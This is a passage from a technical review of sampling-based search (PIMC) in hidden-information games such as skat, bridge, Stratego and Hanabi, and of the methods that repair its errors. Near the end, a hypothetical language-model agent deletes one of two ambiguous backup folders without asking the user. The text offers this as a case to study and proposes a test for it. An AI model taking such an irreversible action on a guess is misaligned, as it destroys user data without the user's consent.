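Suppose leaf correlation is 0, so that one of the two final choices always wins and the other always loses. With everything visible, whoever moves last will pick the winning one, so every earlier move gets the same score and PIMC chooses at random until the last decision. In the real game, the last player may not know which choice wins. One early move might lead to a final decision where "left" wins in seven of the eight worlds, and another to one where it wins in only four. An equilibrium player takes this difference into account, but PIMC scores the two moves equally. This is the same error as in Ginsberg's example of the postponed guess, but here it affects every move before the last.

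A strong bias toward one player helped PIMC slightly when leaf correlation was medium or low. When the same player wins most of the settled endings, the decisions just before the end also matter less often.

PIMC lost the most at middling values of the disambiguation factor. When players learn almost nothing during the game, luck decides most of it, and even an equilibrium player can't gain much advantage. When players learn nearly everything right away, PIMC's assumption is nearly true. In between, players learn enough for skill to matter, but enough stays hidden for PIMC to go wrong.

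A small loss to the equilibrium player can mean that PIMC plays a game well, or that skilled play makes little difference in that game. The comparison with the random player helps to separate these cases. At low disambiguation, PIMC lost little to the equilibrium player but hardly did better than moving at random. At high disambiguation, it also lost little, but the random player lost badly.

The one exception to the rule about leaf correlation was in games with a disambiguation factor between about 0.7 and 0.9, where a low correlation helped PIMC. Players soon learn the hidden facts in such games, and if the result is still open by then, PIMC can play the rest perfectly.

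### Skat and hearts

Long and colleagues then measured two real games, skat and hearts. In skat, the winner of an auction plays alone against the other two players. For each of the three main types of skat contract, the researchers took 10,000 deals that human players had bid on. In each deal, they played cards at random to reach 1,000 positions just before the end, and checked whether the remaining choices in each position led to different results. They did the same for 3,000 deals of hearts, with 500 positions in each.

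In both games, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and the disambiguation factor was close to 0.6. Bias varied widely from hand to hand. In artificial games with similar values, PIMC lost only about 0.1 points a game to the equilibrium player, which is like winning 45% of the time instead of 50%, and did about 0.4 points better than random play. Kuhn poker has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a disambiguation factor of 0, values at which PIMC does little better than random play.

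These results fit PIMC's record in card games and poker, but those games are at opposite ends of the range. Long and colleagues point out that they measured no real game in the middle, where a prediction would test the theory better.

Skat is too large to solve, so they tested the prediction on its endings. With three tricks left, only 11 cards remain unplayed, and CFR can solve the position. About 15% of skat deals are still undecided at that point. In 3,000 of these, PIMC scored 0.42 fewer tournament points per deal than the CFR solution. Averaged over all deals, the loss is 0.063 points, or 11.3 over the 180 deals of a typical tournament. The standard deviation of a player's score is 778, so luck affects the result far more than this loss does.

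The test was rather favorable to PIMC. Both players assumed that every arrangement of the hidden cards was equally likely, except those that gave a player a suit they were known to have run out of. This removed most of the errors that come from failing to learn from earlier play. CFR also isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium in a three-player game, although it often finds strong strategies.

The test also covered only three of the ten tricks. Long estimates that the loss of 0.42 points would come to about 76 points a tournament if it applied to complete deals, but he calls this "a big assumption". Another of his experiments suggests that the loss may be larger. He compared Kermit, his PIMC-based skat program, with a much slower version that used further PIMC searches to predict the other players' moves. The slower version gained less than 0.5 points a deal when play started from the eighth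 trick, and 1.2 when it started from the sixth. A thousand deals is a small sample for a game with so much luck, but the difference is what one would expect if PIMC's mistakes add up over a hand. Even so, Kermit plays at about the level of human experts.

### What an average leaves out

The endgame test shows that PIMC's late mistakes will rarely decide a skat tournament, but individual mistakes could still be large. An average loss of 0.42 points per deal could come from losing 0.42 on every deal or 42 on one deal in a hundred.

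Long describes a skat hand where the loss is severe. There are no trumps, and an ace beats a ten. The solo player has the ace of diamonds and the tens of clubs and spades, and must discard one card and then win both remaining tricks. The next player has the aces of clubs and spades.

The right play is to discard a ten and lead the ace of diamonds. The opponent then has to throw away one of the two black aces without knowing which ten is still in play, and will guess wrong half the time. But in every world that PIMC solves, the opponent can see the ten and keeps the correct ace. PIMC therefore scores every line of play as a loss, and is as likely to lead the ten, which always loses, as the ace, which wins half the time.

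Kermit avoids this mistake because it breaks ties by collecting as many card points as it can. In another of Long's hands, the same tie-break makes it discard the ace it needs for a 50% chance of winning. Kermit makes this error only if it has correctly inferred its opponents' cards. When its inference is less certain, it keeps the ace because doing so is better in some of the deals it samples. Better inference therefore makes it play worse in this hand.

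A high leaf correlation doesn't rule out hands like these, because it is an average over the whole game. Long and colleagues suggest measuring each hand before playing it and choosing a method based on the result. That would help most if the dangerous hands had unusual measurements, but the researchers didn't check whether they do.

The measures also can't predict how PIMC will do against an opponent who adapts, since the equilibrium player in the experiments never tried to exploit it. In Kuhn poker, PIMC was competitive with an equilibrium player but lost to an opponent who adapted. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address this, and Long later wrote that exploitability may be PIMC's greatest weakness in some types of game.

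Adding a seemingly better model of the hidden facts doesn't necessarily help. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes search programs that a language model improved through repeated rounds of variation and selection, though reducing exploitability wasn't one of the goals. When the researchers switched on a component that resamples possible worlds, exploitability rose from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker (a small poker game) and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice.

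The artificial games also leave out tests in which a player must give something up to learn a hidden fact. Information in these games arrives at the same average rate whichever way a player moves, much as requests reach a cloud company whatever it does with its servers.

When an agent must give something up to run a test, the disambiguation factor could be misleading, because Long and colleagues' method estimates it from random play. In the example of the drone that can climb to look for a car, a drone moving at random would sometimes climb and see the whole grid, which would raise the measured factor. The planner described earlier never climbs, so it would learn much more slowly than the measurement suggests.

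### A card game with 2^101 hidden states

*Legends of Code and Magic* is a card game designed for AI research. Each player builds a 30-card deck from a pool of 120 randomly generated cards, then uses it in a battle to reduce the opponent's health to zero. The battle starts with about 2^101 possible hidden states, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas Hold'em.

ByteRL won the 2022 competition with a neural network and no search. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, argued that current search methods were unusable in such games because a program can't list all the states that fit its beliefs. PIMC doesn't need to list them, and Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code*, reports an agent that beat ByteRL by sampling.

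Rubin's agent starts with a network trained to imitate the competition's runner-up. Each turn, it builds several complete plans for that turn. It then samples up to 384 possible worlds, simulates the opponent's next turn in each, and uses the network to estimate who is winning. It carries out the plan with the best average estimate, all within the competition's 200-millisecond limit.

The agent narrowly beat ByteRL, winning 51.35% of 10,000 games (95% confidence interval 50.37% to 52.33%). Rubin had fixed the number of games in advance. Without search, the same network won only 26.8% of its games. A version that knew the opponent's deck, and whose network had learned from ByteRL's games, won 60.4% of 500 games. In other tests, the agent kept improving as it considered more plans, but sampling more than about 32 worlds didn't help.

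Rubin measured Long and colleagues' three properties and concluded that all of them favoured PIMC. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, partly because Rubin measured leaf correlation differently. Rubin sampled two possible worlds, played both out, and checked whether the same player won, whereas Long and colleagues' measure is about whether the last choice within a single world changes the result.

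The two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose the last move decides the game, and moving left wins in every world. Leaf correlation is 0 by the original definition, but two worlds played out sensibly always have the same winner, and PIMC would play the game perfectly. The original measure works in the artificial games because the program sets the payoffs separately in each world, so when the last move matters, the right move usually varies from world to world. Rubin's version may be a more direct test of whether the hidden facts matter, but nobody has calibrated it against PIMC's losses, as Long and colleagues did with the original measure.

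Rubin also counts a bias near 0.5 as favourable. In the artificial games this was, if anything, the least favourable value, though the effect was small.

A more serious difficulty is that Rubin's agent hardly plans as if the hidden cards were visible. It scores the same complete plan in every sampled world, as the information-set rule requires. After one reply from the opponent, it relies on a network that is given only its own player's cards, so strategy fusion is unlikely to arise. The result is good evidence that sampling can help in a game with far too many possible worlds to list, but weaker evidence on whether solving those worlds with all the cards visible would be harmless.

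### Training an opponent to win

Rubin also tested whether an opponent could learn to exploit the agent, using a method from Haluška and Schmid. They trained a network to copy ByteRL's moves, then let it improve by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of ByteRL. When trained on 32 card pools, this attacker won 90.4% of its games. Rubin repeated this attack and then trained attackers against two versions of the searching agent.

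| Defender | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 worlds | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 worlds | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The searching agents resisted the attack much better than ByteRL, which suggests that avoiding search doesn't make a program hard to exploit. But the attackers still won well over half their games. The version that sampled more worlds did worse, although Rubin trained only one attacker against each defender, so the difference may be due to chance.

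Unlike the agent that won the 10,000-game match, the defenders in this test knew the opponent's deck, and they sampled far fewer worlds. Rubin didn't test the winning agent in this way and thinks it is probably more exploitable.

Even for the defenders Rubin tested, the figures are only a lower limit, since a better attacker might win more. The figure for ByteRL also depends on the small number of card pools. When Haluška and Schmid used 1,024 pools, their attacker's win rate fell to 54.2%. In the real game, the cards are new every time.

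The main result covers only the battle, with ByteRL choosing one deck for both players. The agent couldn't have entered the competition in this form because it needed about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, and the limit was 256 megabytes. It also relied on a graphics processor, which the competition may not have supported.

### AlphaZero with sampled worlds

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a neural network to guide its search. Its search only works when the whole board is visible. In *AlphaZe∗∗*, Blüml, Czech and Kersting (2023) adapted AlphaZero to games with hidden information as simply as they could, by sampling a few worlds, running a separate search in each, and averaging the resulting move probabilities.

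AlphaZe∗∗ played Barrage Stratego, a board game in which each player has eight pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see until the pieces fight. With a large search budget, it won 59.6% of its games on average against five programs. It won over 70% against the four that used handwritten rules, but only 4% to 16% against the fifth, P2SRO, which learns by repeatedly training new strategies against a mixture of its old ones. A test against the handwritten programs alone would have made PIMC look well suited to the game.

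Sampling more worlds didn't reliably help. Three worlds per move worked better than six or twelve, and performance recovered only at twenty. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to strategy fusion. They also saw the program change its plan from one move to the next because it drew new worlds each time. They call this problem "strategy hopping".

In *MAPLE*, Li, Guei and colleagues (2026) used AlphaZe∗∗ as a baseline in phantom Go and Dark Hex, two games where players can't see each other's stones. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Their own program evaluates all the sampled worlds in a single shared search, so it can't plan a different continuation for each. They tested it with worlds drawn at random and with worlds chosen by a network trained to recognise likely ones. All the programs sampled five worlds per move and played the same set of opponents.

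| Method | Wins in phantom Go | Wins in Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Separate search in each world (AlphaZe∗∗) | 59.0% | 67.9% |
| Shared search, random worlds | 76.9% | 60.8% |
| Shared search, likelier worlds | 88.5% | 82.2% |

In phantom Go, the shared search's win rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of searching the worlds separately, even with random worlds. In Dark Hex, the shared search did slightly worse until it had better worlds. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the larger board allows many more possible positions, so the choice of sample matters more. The opponents were earlier versions of the same three programs, so the results compare the methods with each other but don't measure how far any of them is from perfect play.

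Planning this way may work less well when moves are hidden. Long and colleagues' artificial games can't test this, because both players see every move. Arjonilla and colleagues tested programs that obey the information-set rule for the first few moves, then treat everything as visible. Waiting three moves before making that switch clearly improved play in Dark Hex, phantom tic-tac-toe and a form of chess with hidden pieces. It made little difference in a card game and in Battleship, where most moves are public.

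Chess results from Arjonilla and colleagues also show the danger of judging a method by one opponent. Waiting two moves reduced strategy fusion but gave worse results than ordinary PIMC. The researchers suggest that PIMC's mistaken strategy happened to work well against the opposing program.

The most impressive recent result with sampled worlds comes from Ataraxos, a program that plays full Stratego, where the pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). One network learns which arrangements are likely, and the program samples from it. A second network then plays out each candidate move in the sampled worlds. This network was trained through self-play on the game with its hidden information, so it doesn't play as if all the pieces were face up. The program uses the results to slightly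 adjust the move probabilities it had already learned, so it can still vary its play and remain hard to predict.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks and told Niemeijer that the program wouldn't adapt, so that he could look for weaknesses and exploit them. Playing 20 games against one person is a less thorough way to find weaknesses than training an attacker over many thousands of games, but it tests play against an opponent who is trying to learn, which the predictions for skat and hearts left out.

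## How can the error be repaired, and at what cost?

PIMC misjudges an action because it reveals the hidden facts immediately afterwards. The simplest repair is to reveal them a few moves later.

### Revealing the hidden facts later

Arjonilla and colleagues call this method Extended PIMC. The program chooses a depth *d* and then works as follows:

1. Sample a possible world and play *d* random moves in it, recording what each player would see along the way.
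2. Estimate the value of the resulting position with everything visible.
3. Repeat many times, and combine the samples into a small game that ends after *d* moves. Situations that a player can't tell apart share one decision point.
4. Solve the small game with a method that obeys the information-set rule, such as counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), and play the first move of the solution.

With *d* = 1, this is ordinary PIMC. With *d* = 2, the turn at the fork is inside the small game, so road B gets its true value of −450 and the traveller takes the gold. The same depth fixes the rock-paper-scissors example, because the second player's reply is now inside the small game and can't depend on a throw that player hasn't seen. An equilibrium solver then computes a value of 0 for staying.

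Arjonilla and colleagues prove that searching one move deeper never increases the number of information sets where the plan creates strategy fusion. They also prove that if this number is above zero, some greater depth reduces it, and that in a game of limited length, searching to the end reduces it to zero. The last result has little practical use in a large game because the number of positions grows quickly with depth. With ten moves available at each turn, a three-move search has 1,000 end positions, compared with ten for PIMC.

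Extended PIMC played 500 games per setting against PIMC, which had one second per move. On a small dark chess board, where players see only the enemy pieces they could capture, Extended PIMC had 100 seconds per move. It won 80% of games at depth 3, 65% at depth 2, and 45% at depth 1, where it is simply PIMC with 100 times as much time per move. With 1,000 seconds, depth 3 won nearly every game of dark chess and Dark Hex, although depth 2 did no better than depth 1 in Dark Hex. Greater depth didn't help in the card game or Battleship.

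The method can still fail if the harm occurs beyond the depth it searches. In the tiger problem with an added option to wait at a penalty of 0.5, a planner that looks two steps ahead values waiting at 9, because it assumes it can wait twice and then learn where the tiger is. It values listening first at 8.5, so it waits, and it makes the same choice at every later step. The same calculation at greater depths shows that the planner must look at least nine steps ahead before it chooses to listen.

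### One tree for all the sampled worlds

Information set Monte Carlo tree search (ISMCTS), the method Whitehouse used in his bluffing experiments, builds one tree for all the sampled worlds instead of solving each world separately. The tree's branches represent what the searching player can distinguish. On each pass, the program samples a new world and follows moves that are legal in it down the tree. It then adds a new position to the tree, finishes the game with quick simulated moves, and updates the average result of every move it chose along the way.

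At each decision, the program usually picks the move with the largest

*V*(*a*) + *C* · √(log *N* / *n*(*a*)).

*V*(*a*) is the move's average result so far, *n*(*a*) is how many times the program has tried it, and *N* is how many times the program has reached that decision. The second term favours moves the program has rarely tried, and *C* sets how strongly.

In Whitehouse's version of the earlier coin problem, a player can take a guaranteed 0.9 or guess the result of a hidden coin toss and win 1 if correct. PIMC chooses to guess. In the shared tree, worlds with heads and worlds with tails lead to the same decision point, so guessing "heads" and guessing "tails" each average about 0.5, and the program takes the 0.9. The tree also has separate branches for different observations, so a test scores higher if it leads to better decisions later.

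This removes most strategy fusion for the searching player, but Arjonilla and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to remove all of it. In their tests, Extended PIMC at depth 3 did better than ISMCTS in all three games with hidden moves. Whitehouse reports that ISMCTS outperformed PIMC overall, despite its poor results in four-in-a-row with hidden moves. ISMCTS needed little enough computation to run in a commercial version of the card game Spades, which had over 2.5 million downloads.

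### When private knowledge leaks to the other players

The bluffing experiments showed that the basic method leaks the searching player's private knowledge to the simulated opponents. This is particularly harmful in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about their cards, and the team scores up to 25 points for playing cards in the right order.

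Suppose player A sees that B has a red two that B could safely play. B has that card in every world A samples, so the simulated B learns to play it whether or not A gives a hint, and hints appear worthless. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* repairs this by dealing B a new hand, consistent with what B knows, whenever the search reaches B's turn. The simulated B will then often play the wrong card without a hint, so giving one improves the result.

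The table shows average scores in four-player games with three seconds per move. "Sensible moves" means that handwritten rules limited the search to at most nine moves instead of up to 32.

| Moves searched | How the program finishes each simulated game | Ordinary search | With new hands dealt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Randomly | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All | By simple rules | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Sensible moves | Randomly | 10.7 | 18.1 |
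| Sensible moves | By simple rules | 9.0 | 19.8 |

Dealing new hands made a large difference only when the program also limited the moves it searched. When it could search every move, simulating play with simple rules helped far more than dealing new hands, because those rules already respond to hints. The simple rules alone score 17.2 in under a millisecond. A version of the program that combined dealing new hands with a learned evaluation won the 2018 Hanabi competition.

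The fix introduces a flaw of its own, because the simulated B may play a card that B doesn't really have, such as a yellow five. The rest of that simulation then takes place in a world A knows is false, but its result still counts towards A's choice. The method also adds no remedy for non-locality.

To hide its own cards, a program can include worlds in which it holds different ones, as the spies in Whitehouse's experiments did with their identities. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2023), in *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games*, draw some worlds from the player's own belief and a share λ from the beliefs of an outsider who sees only public information. They measured how much an opponent who knew PIMC's strategy could win against it in a three-dice version of liar's dice, a game of bluffing about hidden rolls. The opponent's possible winnings fell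 from 0.313 points a game with λ = 0 to 0.235 with λ = 0.4, but rose to 0.458 with λ = 1, where the player ignored its own dice. In Leduc poker, mixing barely reduced these winnings, and λ = 1 more than doubled them. The method is easy to add, but λ has to be tuned for each game.

### Comparing plans across every sampled deal

The αμ algorithm of Cazenave and Ventos deals with both strategy fusion and non-locality for a bridge declarer. It represents each plan as a vector of wins and losses across the sampled deals, so a plan that wins the first two deals and loses the third is [1 1 0]. Ginsberg's achievable sets use a similar idea, but αμ can stop at any depth and still give an answer.

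At the declarer's turn, the program collects the vectors from every available card and discards any that another vector matches or beats in every deal. It keeps the others, even those with poor averages, because a plan that looks weak at this point may fit better with the rest of the game.

At the defenders' turn, the declarer needs a plan for each card they might play, and the program assumes they will play the most damaging card in each deal. Suppose one defensive card leaves the declarer a choice of [0 1 1] or [1 1 0], and another leaves [1 1 0] or [1 0 1]. The program forms all four combinations and takes the worse result in each deal:

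| | Second card: [1 1 0] | Second card: [1 0 1] |
|---|---|---|
| First card: [0 1 1] | [0 1 0] | [0 0 1] |
| First card: [1 1 0] | [1 1 0] | [1 0 0] |

It keeps [1 1 0] and [0 0 1] and discards the others, since [1 1 0] is at least as good as each of them in every deal. The same procedure finds the right move at X in the earlier non-locality example.

The program looks ahead a fixed number of the declarer's moves, then solves each deal double dummy. Looking one move ahead gives PIMC. Cazenave and Ventos compared search depths on the same 500 deals, with a nine-trick no-trump contract. They chose deals for which PIMC estimated a 30% to 70% chance of success.

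| Declarer's moves searched | Contracts made, 20 worlds | Contracts made, 40 worlds | Time per move, 20 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PIMC) | 60.2% | 62.4% | 0.10 seconds |
| 2 | 63.0% | 62.4% | 0.36 seconds |
| 3 | 62.0% | 63.2% | 1.23 seconds |

Cazenave and Ventos conclude that αμ improves on PIMC, but their results are weak evidence of this. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the largest gain, from 60.2% to 63.0%, is 14 deals. Playing the same deals at each depth makes the comparison more precise than the separate errors suggest. How much more precise depends on how many deals ended differently between depths, which they don't report. If 50 did, a net gain of 14 would be about two standard errors, and if 100 did, it would be about 1.4 standard errors. Doubling PIMC's sampled worlds from 20 to 40 helped about as much as searching deeper.

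In *Optimizing αμ*, Cazenave, Legras and Ventos (2021) later settled the matter for contracts in which the declarer must win all 13 tricks. They tested both programs on 10,000 such deals and counted the deals where only one succeeded.

| Defenders | Deals where the results differed | Share of these won by αμ | αμ's net gain in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMC | 757 | 55.1% | 77 |
| WBridge5, a champion bridge program | 687 | 56.9% | 95 |
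| Players who see every card | 467 | 64.7% | 137 |

The results are between about three and seven standard errors from an even split, so the improvement is real, but it is only around one extra contract per hundred deals. PIMC's performance levelled off below αμ's as both programs sampled more worlds, up to 320. Searching three or four of the declarer's moves did no better than searching two. Shortcuts that left the answer unchanged made a three-move search about three times faster.

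αμ gained most against defenders who could see every card, which is how it models all defenders. It therefore can't exploit a defender's ignorance. Bounan and Edelkamp (2024), in *Trick Costs for αµ and New Relatives*, give a two-trick example with clubs as trumps. The player to lead has the ace of clubs and the two of spades. The opponent has the aces of spades and hearts, and doesn't know whether the leader's other card is a spade or a heart.

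If the leader plays the ace of clubs first, the opponent must guess which ace to discard, and the leader wins 1.5 tricks on average. Playing the two first wins only one trick. αμ values both lines at one trick because it assumes the opponent will keep the right ace.

Bounan and Edelkamp's alternative, called Fusion, gives each simulated player only that player's knowledge. It chooses correctly here, but in their bridge tests it scored five percentage points below PIMC. It also required a lot of computation, because its samples had to cover each possible hand for every player. A more accurate model of what opponents know doesn't necessarily improve play if the program has only enough computing power for a shallow search.

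### Simulating players who cannot see the cards

*Recursive Monte Carlo search* changes how the program evaluates each sampled deal. After trying a candidate card, the program has four PIMC players finish the hand instead of solving the deal face up. Each player sees only the cards a real player would see, so a simulated defender may misjudge where the king is, and a simulated declarer may guess wrong about the queen. Long's slower skat program, described earlier, used the same idea.

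Bouzy, Rimbaud and Ventos tested this in *Recursive Monte Carlo Search for Bridge Card Play*, using 100 bridge deals without bidding or trumps. The recursive program and PIMC each played every deal from both sides. The best recursive version won 0.58 more tricks per deal than PIMC, with a standard error of about 0.15. It did better on 49 deals, worse on 16 and the same on 35. The paper reports the best result from many combinations of sample sizes, so 0.58 probably overstates the gain. But several similar settings also gained around half a trick, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

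Half a trick is a large advantage in bridge, but some of the best settings needed about five hours per deal. A version that took under half an hour gained only 0.19 tricks.

Bouzy and colleagues also tried players who themselves ran recursive searches, with hands of only five cards. With random play at the lowest level, one layer of recursion gained 0.10 tricks over PIMC, two gained 0.20 and three gained 0.16. The third layer didn't improve on the second, although 100 deals took about four days. Recursion also leaves some of the original error in place, because the simulated players use PIMC and so still put off guesses and ignore the value of information when they choose their own moves.

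### Planning over what one agent will believe

For a single agent, *POMCP* searches directly over future beliefs. David Silver and Joel Veness introduced it in 2010 in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. Much like ISMCTS, it builds a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and observations. Each simulation starts from one sampled state, but the program chooses actions using only the averages for the current sequence, so its choices can't depend on facts the agent hasn't observed.

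In the tiger problem, half the simulations start with the tiger on the left. Among those where the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, it is there in about 85%, so opening the right-hand door next does fairly well. Among those where the agent waits, the split stays even and opening either door does badly. With enough simulations, the program learns that listening is better than waiting. It needs only a simulator and doesn't have to calculate the belief exactly, because the states that reach each branch serve as a sample of it.

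After a real action and observation, the program keeps the matching branch and uses its states as the new belief. This works badly when the observation was unlikely. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance, only about ten of 10,000 simulated states will match it, and the next plan will rest on those ten. To reduce this problem, Silver and Veness add slightly altered copies of the surviving states. They used POMCP on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, so a large number of states alone doesn't rule the method out. Long plans with many possible observations are harder, since each branch gets fewer simulations.

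POMCP treats other players as part of the environment. It can plan against an opponent whose behaviour is in the simulator, but it doesn't compute how that opponent should respond to POMCP's strategy.

### Beliefs that all players share

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker announces a rule before moving: "I'll bet a king, check a queen, and bet a jack one time in three." An observer who sees no cards can work out that when the player bets, they have a king 75% of the time and a jack 25% of the time. If the player instead announces that they never bluff, a bet must mean a king.

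In shared-belief search, a move is a whole rule for what to do with each possible hand, and a position is the set of probabilities an observer assigns to those hands. The search evaluates each rule with the beliefs it would produce, so it doesn't have to fix the plan or the beliefs first. It can therefore value a bluff for making the player's bets with a king harder to read. The method assumes that the opponent knows the player's rule. Real players don't announce their rules, but an equilibrium strategy loses nothing if the opponent knows it.

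ReBeL, which Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, combined this search with a neural network that learned the value of shared beliefs through self-play. It reached superhuman strength in two-player no-limit Hold'em. In 2023, Martin Schmid and colleagues published Student of Games, which used one method for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard. It solves a small part of the game with CFR while adding promising new positions to that part.

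These methods must represent every private situation the players might be in. Two-player Hold'em has only about 1.6 million combinations of private hands. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* estimates that a player of fog-of-war chess, a full-sized version of dark chess, may face a billion possible positions. The set that shared-belief search would have to consider can reach 10¹⁸ positions, because it includes positions that one player has ruled out but the other might think are still possible, and so on.

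Obscuro, the program in that paper, avoids listing this set. It keeps all the positions that fit its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples up to a few hundred for each move. It also considers positions the opponent might think are possible, but drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. It then repeatedly solves the remaining game with a variant of CFR and extends the most relevant lines. Some of the dropped positions could matter, so the method has no general guarantee.

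Obscuro beat the top-rated human player 16–4 in a 20-game match, even though the human could study the first ten games overnight. It also scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program. Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware in both cases.

Obscuro's search takes hidden information into account, but it still uses a clairvoyant value at the end of each line, where it scores the position with Stockfish, a normal chess program that sees every piece. The full program scored 81.9% against a version that counted only pieces and visible squares, though that simpler version still narrowly beat the previous best program. Obscuro's designers suggest learning an evaluation for games that have no equivalent of Stockfish.

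Sokota and colleagues already used learned networks in Ataraxos, the Stratego program described earlier. With the same techniques, they beat three multiple-time world champions at Barrage Stratego and set a record in Hanabi. They report using orders of magnitude less computation and data than earlier Stratego projects.

A program can also play without search. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The network avoids strategy fusion because it receives only its own player's observations. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Most of the computation happens before play begins, and a different game requires new training.

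### Charging for knowledge the agent will not have

Another repair keeps the separate solutions but subtracts a penalty when a plan benefits from hidden facts. David Brown, James Smith and Peng Sun developed the general theory in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2010). They call the clairvoyant problem an *information relaxation* because it relaxes the rule that a decision can depend only on what the agent knows.

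Write *u*(*w*, *c*) for the payoff of plan *c* in world *w*, and *z*(*w*, *c*) for the penalty. The planner calculates

Σ *b*(*w*) · [max over *c* of (*u*(*w*, *c*) − *z*(*w*, *c*))].

The penalty must average zero or less for any plan the agent could really follow:

Σ *b*(*w*) · *z*(*w*, *c*) ≤ 0.

This condition ensures that the planner's result is an upper limit on what the agent can achieve, even if the penalty is poor. Subtracting the penalty can't lower the best real plan's average payoff, and choosing the best plan separately in each world can only raise the total.

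In the two-road example, "B, then left" scores 100 if the jewels are on the left and −1,000 if they are on the right, averaging −450. A perfect penalty equals the score in each world minus this average. It subtracts 550 when the turn is correct and adds 550 when it is wrong. Both turns then score −450 in both worlds, so even a planner that sees where the jewels are prefers the gold.

An imperfect penalty can still help. With half the full penalty, the correct turn scores 100 − 275 = −175, which is still too high but well below the gold's score of 10. A sixth of the full penalty is enough to change the decision.

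For a plan with several steps, a good penalty compares the value of what happens next with the value the agent should have expected, given what it knew:

*z* = Σ [*G*(next situation) − E(*G*(next situation) | what the agent knows, its action)], summed over the steps.

*G* is an estimate of how much the agent can still gain from each situation. If *G* is exact, the upper limit equals the true value of the best plan. But finding the exact *G* requires solving the original problem, so a planner has to use an approximation. A penalty that depends on the agent's changing belief can also make each world much harder to solve.

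The method is especially useful for checking a plan produced by another method. Simulating the plan gives a value the agent can achieve, and the penalised calculation gives a limit no plan can beat. If the two are close, no other plan can do much better. Brown and colleagues used the method for inventory control with changing demand and for pricing financial options, and found tight limits with relatively little extra computation. The basic theory covers a single decision-maker, so it doesn't provide a way to bluff.

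### Choosing a repair

The table compares the methods as their designers normally use them. "Observation" means finding things out, and "concealment" means keeping an opponent from finding them out.

| Method | Removes strategy fusion | Removes non-locality | Values observation | Values concealment | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMC | No | No | No | No | Low |
| Extended PIMC | For the first *d* moves | No | If it pays off within *d* moves | For hidden moves within the search, but not cards already held | Rises quickly with *d* |
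| ISMCTS | Mostly, for the searching player | Only partly, with added inference | Yes | No | Moderate |
| ISMCTS with new hands dealt | Mostly, for all players | No | Yes | Little tested; it does value informing a partner | Moderate |
| αμ | For the declarer's moves within the search | Within the search, against all-seeing defenders | Within the search | No | About 4 times PIMC for two moves, 13 times for three |
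| Recursive Monte Carlo search | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Up to hours per bridge deal |
| POMCP | Yes, with enough simulations | Not applicable to one agent | Yes | Only against opponents in its simulator | Many simulations per move |
| Shared-belief search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High; rises with the number of private situations |
| Information-relaxation penalties | As far as the penalty is accurate | Not designed for games | As far as the penalty is accurate | No | One harder solution per world, plus an estimate of future values |

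## Do language-model agents guess where they should ask?

Suppose a user tells a language-model agent to delete "the old backup folder", but the computer has two. The agent picks one and deletes it. Like the traveller who takes road B, it has committed to a plan that works only with knowledge it doesn't have. But this resemblance to PIMC doesn't show that the agent sampled possible worlds and solved them. It may have missed the second folder, or wrongly judged that the user almost certainly meant the first. Its training may also have rewarded finishing tasks but never asking questions. The repairs in the previous section change how a planner values its actions, so they wouldn't help an agent that never noticed the ambiguity.

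A test could separate some of these explanations by giving the agent a choice between a useful question with a small penalty and a useless delay with a smaller one, as in the tiger problem with the option to wait. The agent would be told that the user is equally likely to mean either of two folders, and that deleting the right one earns 10 points and deleting the wrong one loses 100. Asking the user loses 1 point and reveals which folder they mean. Rereading a log that mentions neither folder loses 0.5 points.

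As with the tiger, an agent that averages over solved worlds will reread the log, which is a useless delay, while one that votes will delete a folder at once. An agent that considers what it will know later will ask which folder to delete. The tester has to state the ambiguity explicitly, because otherwise an agent that overlooked the second folder would behave just like one that votes.

None of the experiments below runs this whole test. They show whether agents ask, and some also show whether the questions are any good.

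### Finding the missing fact

In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the goal is to find how many she has left. The model chose a question from a list, and its choice counted as correct if the answer would make the problem solvable.

The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school mathematics. The highest score on logic puzzles was 49.9%, by OpenAI's o1-preview, and the highest on block-stacking problems was 47.3%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. An ordinary search program looking ten steps deep scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the block problems.

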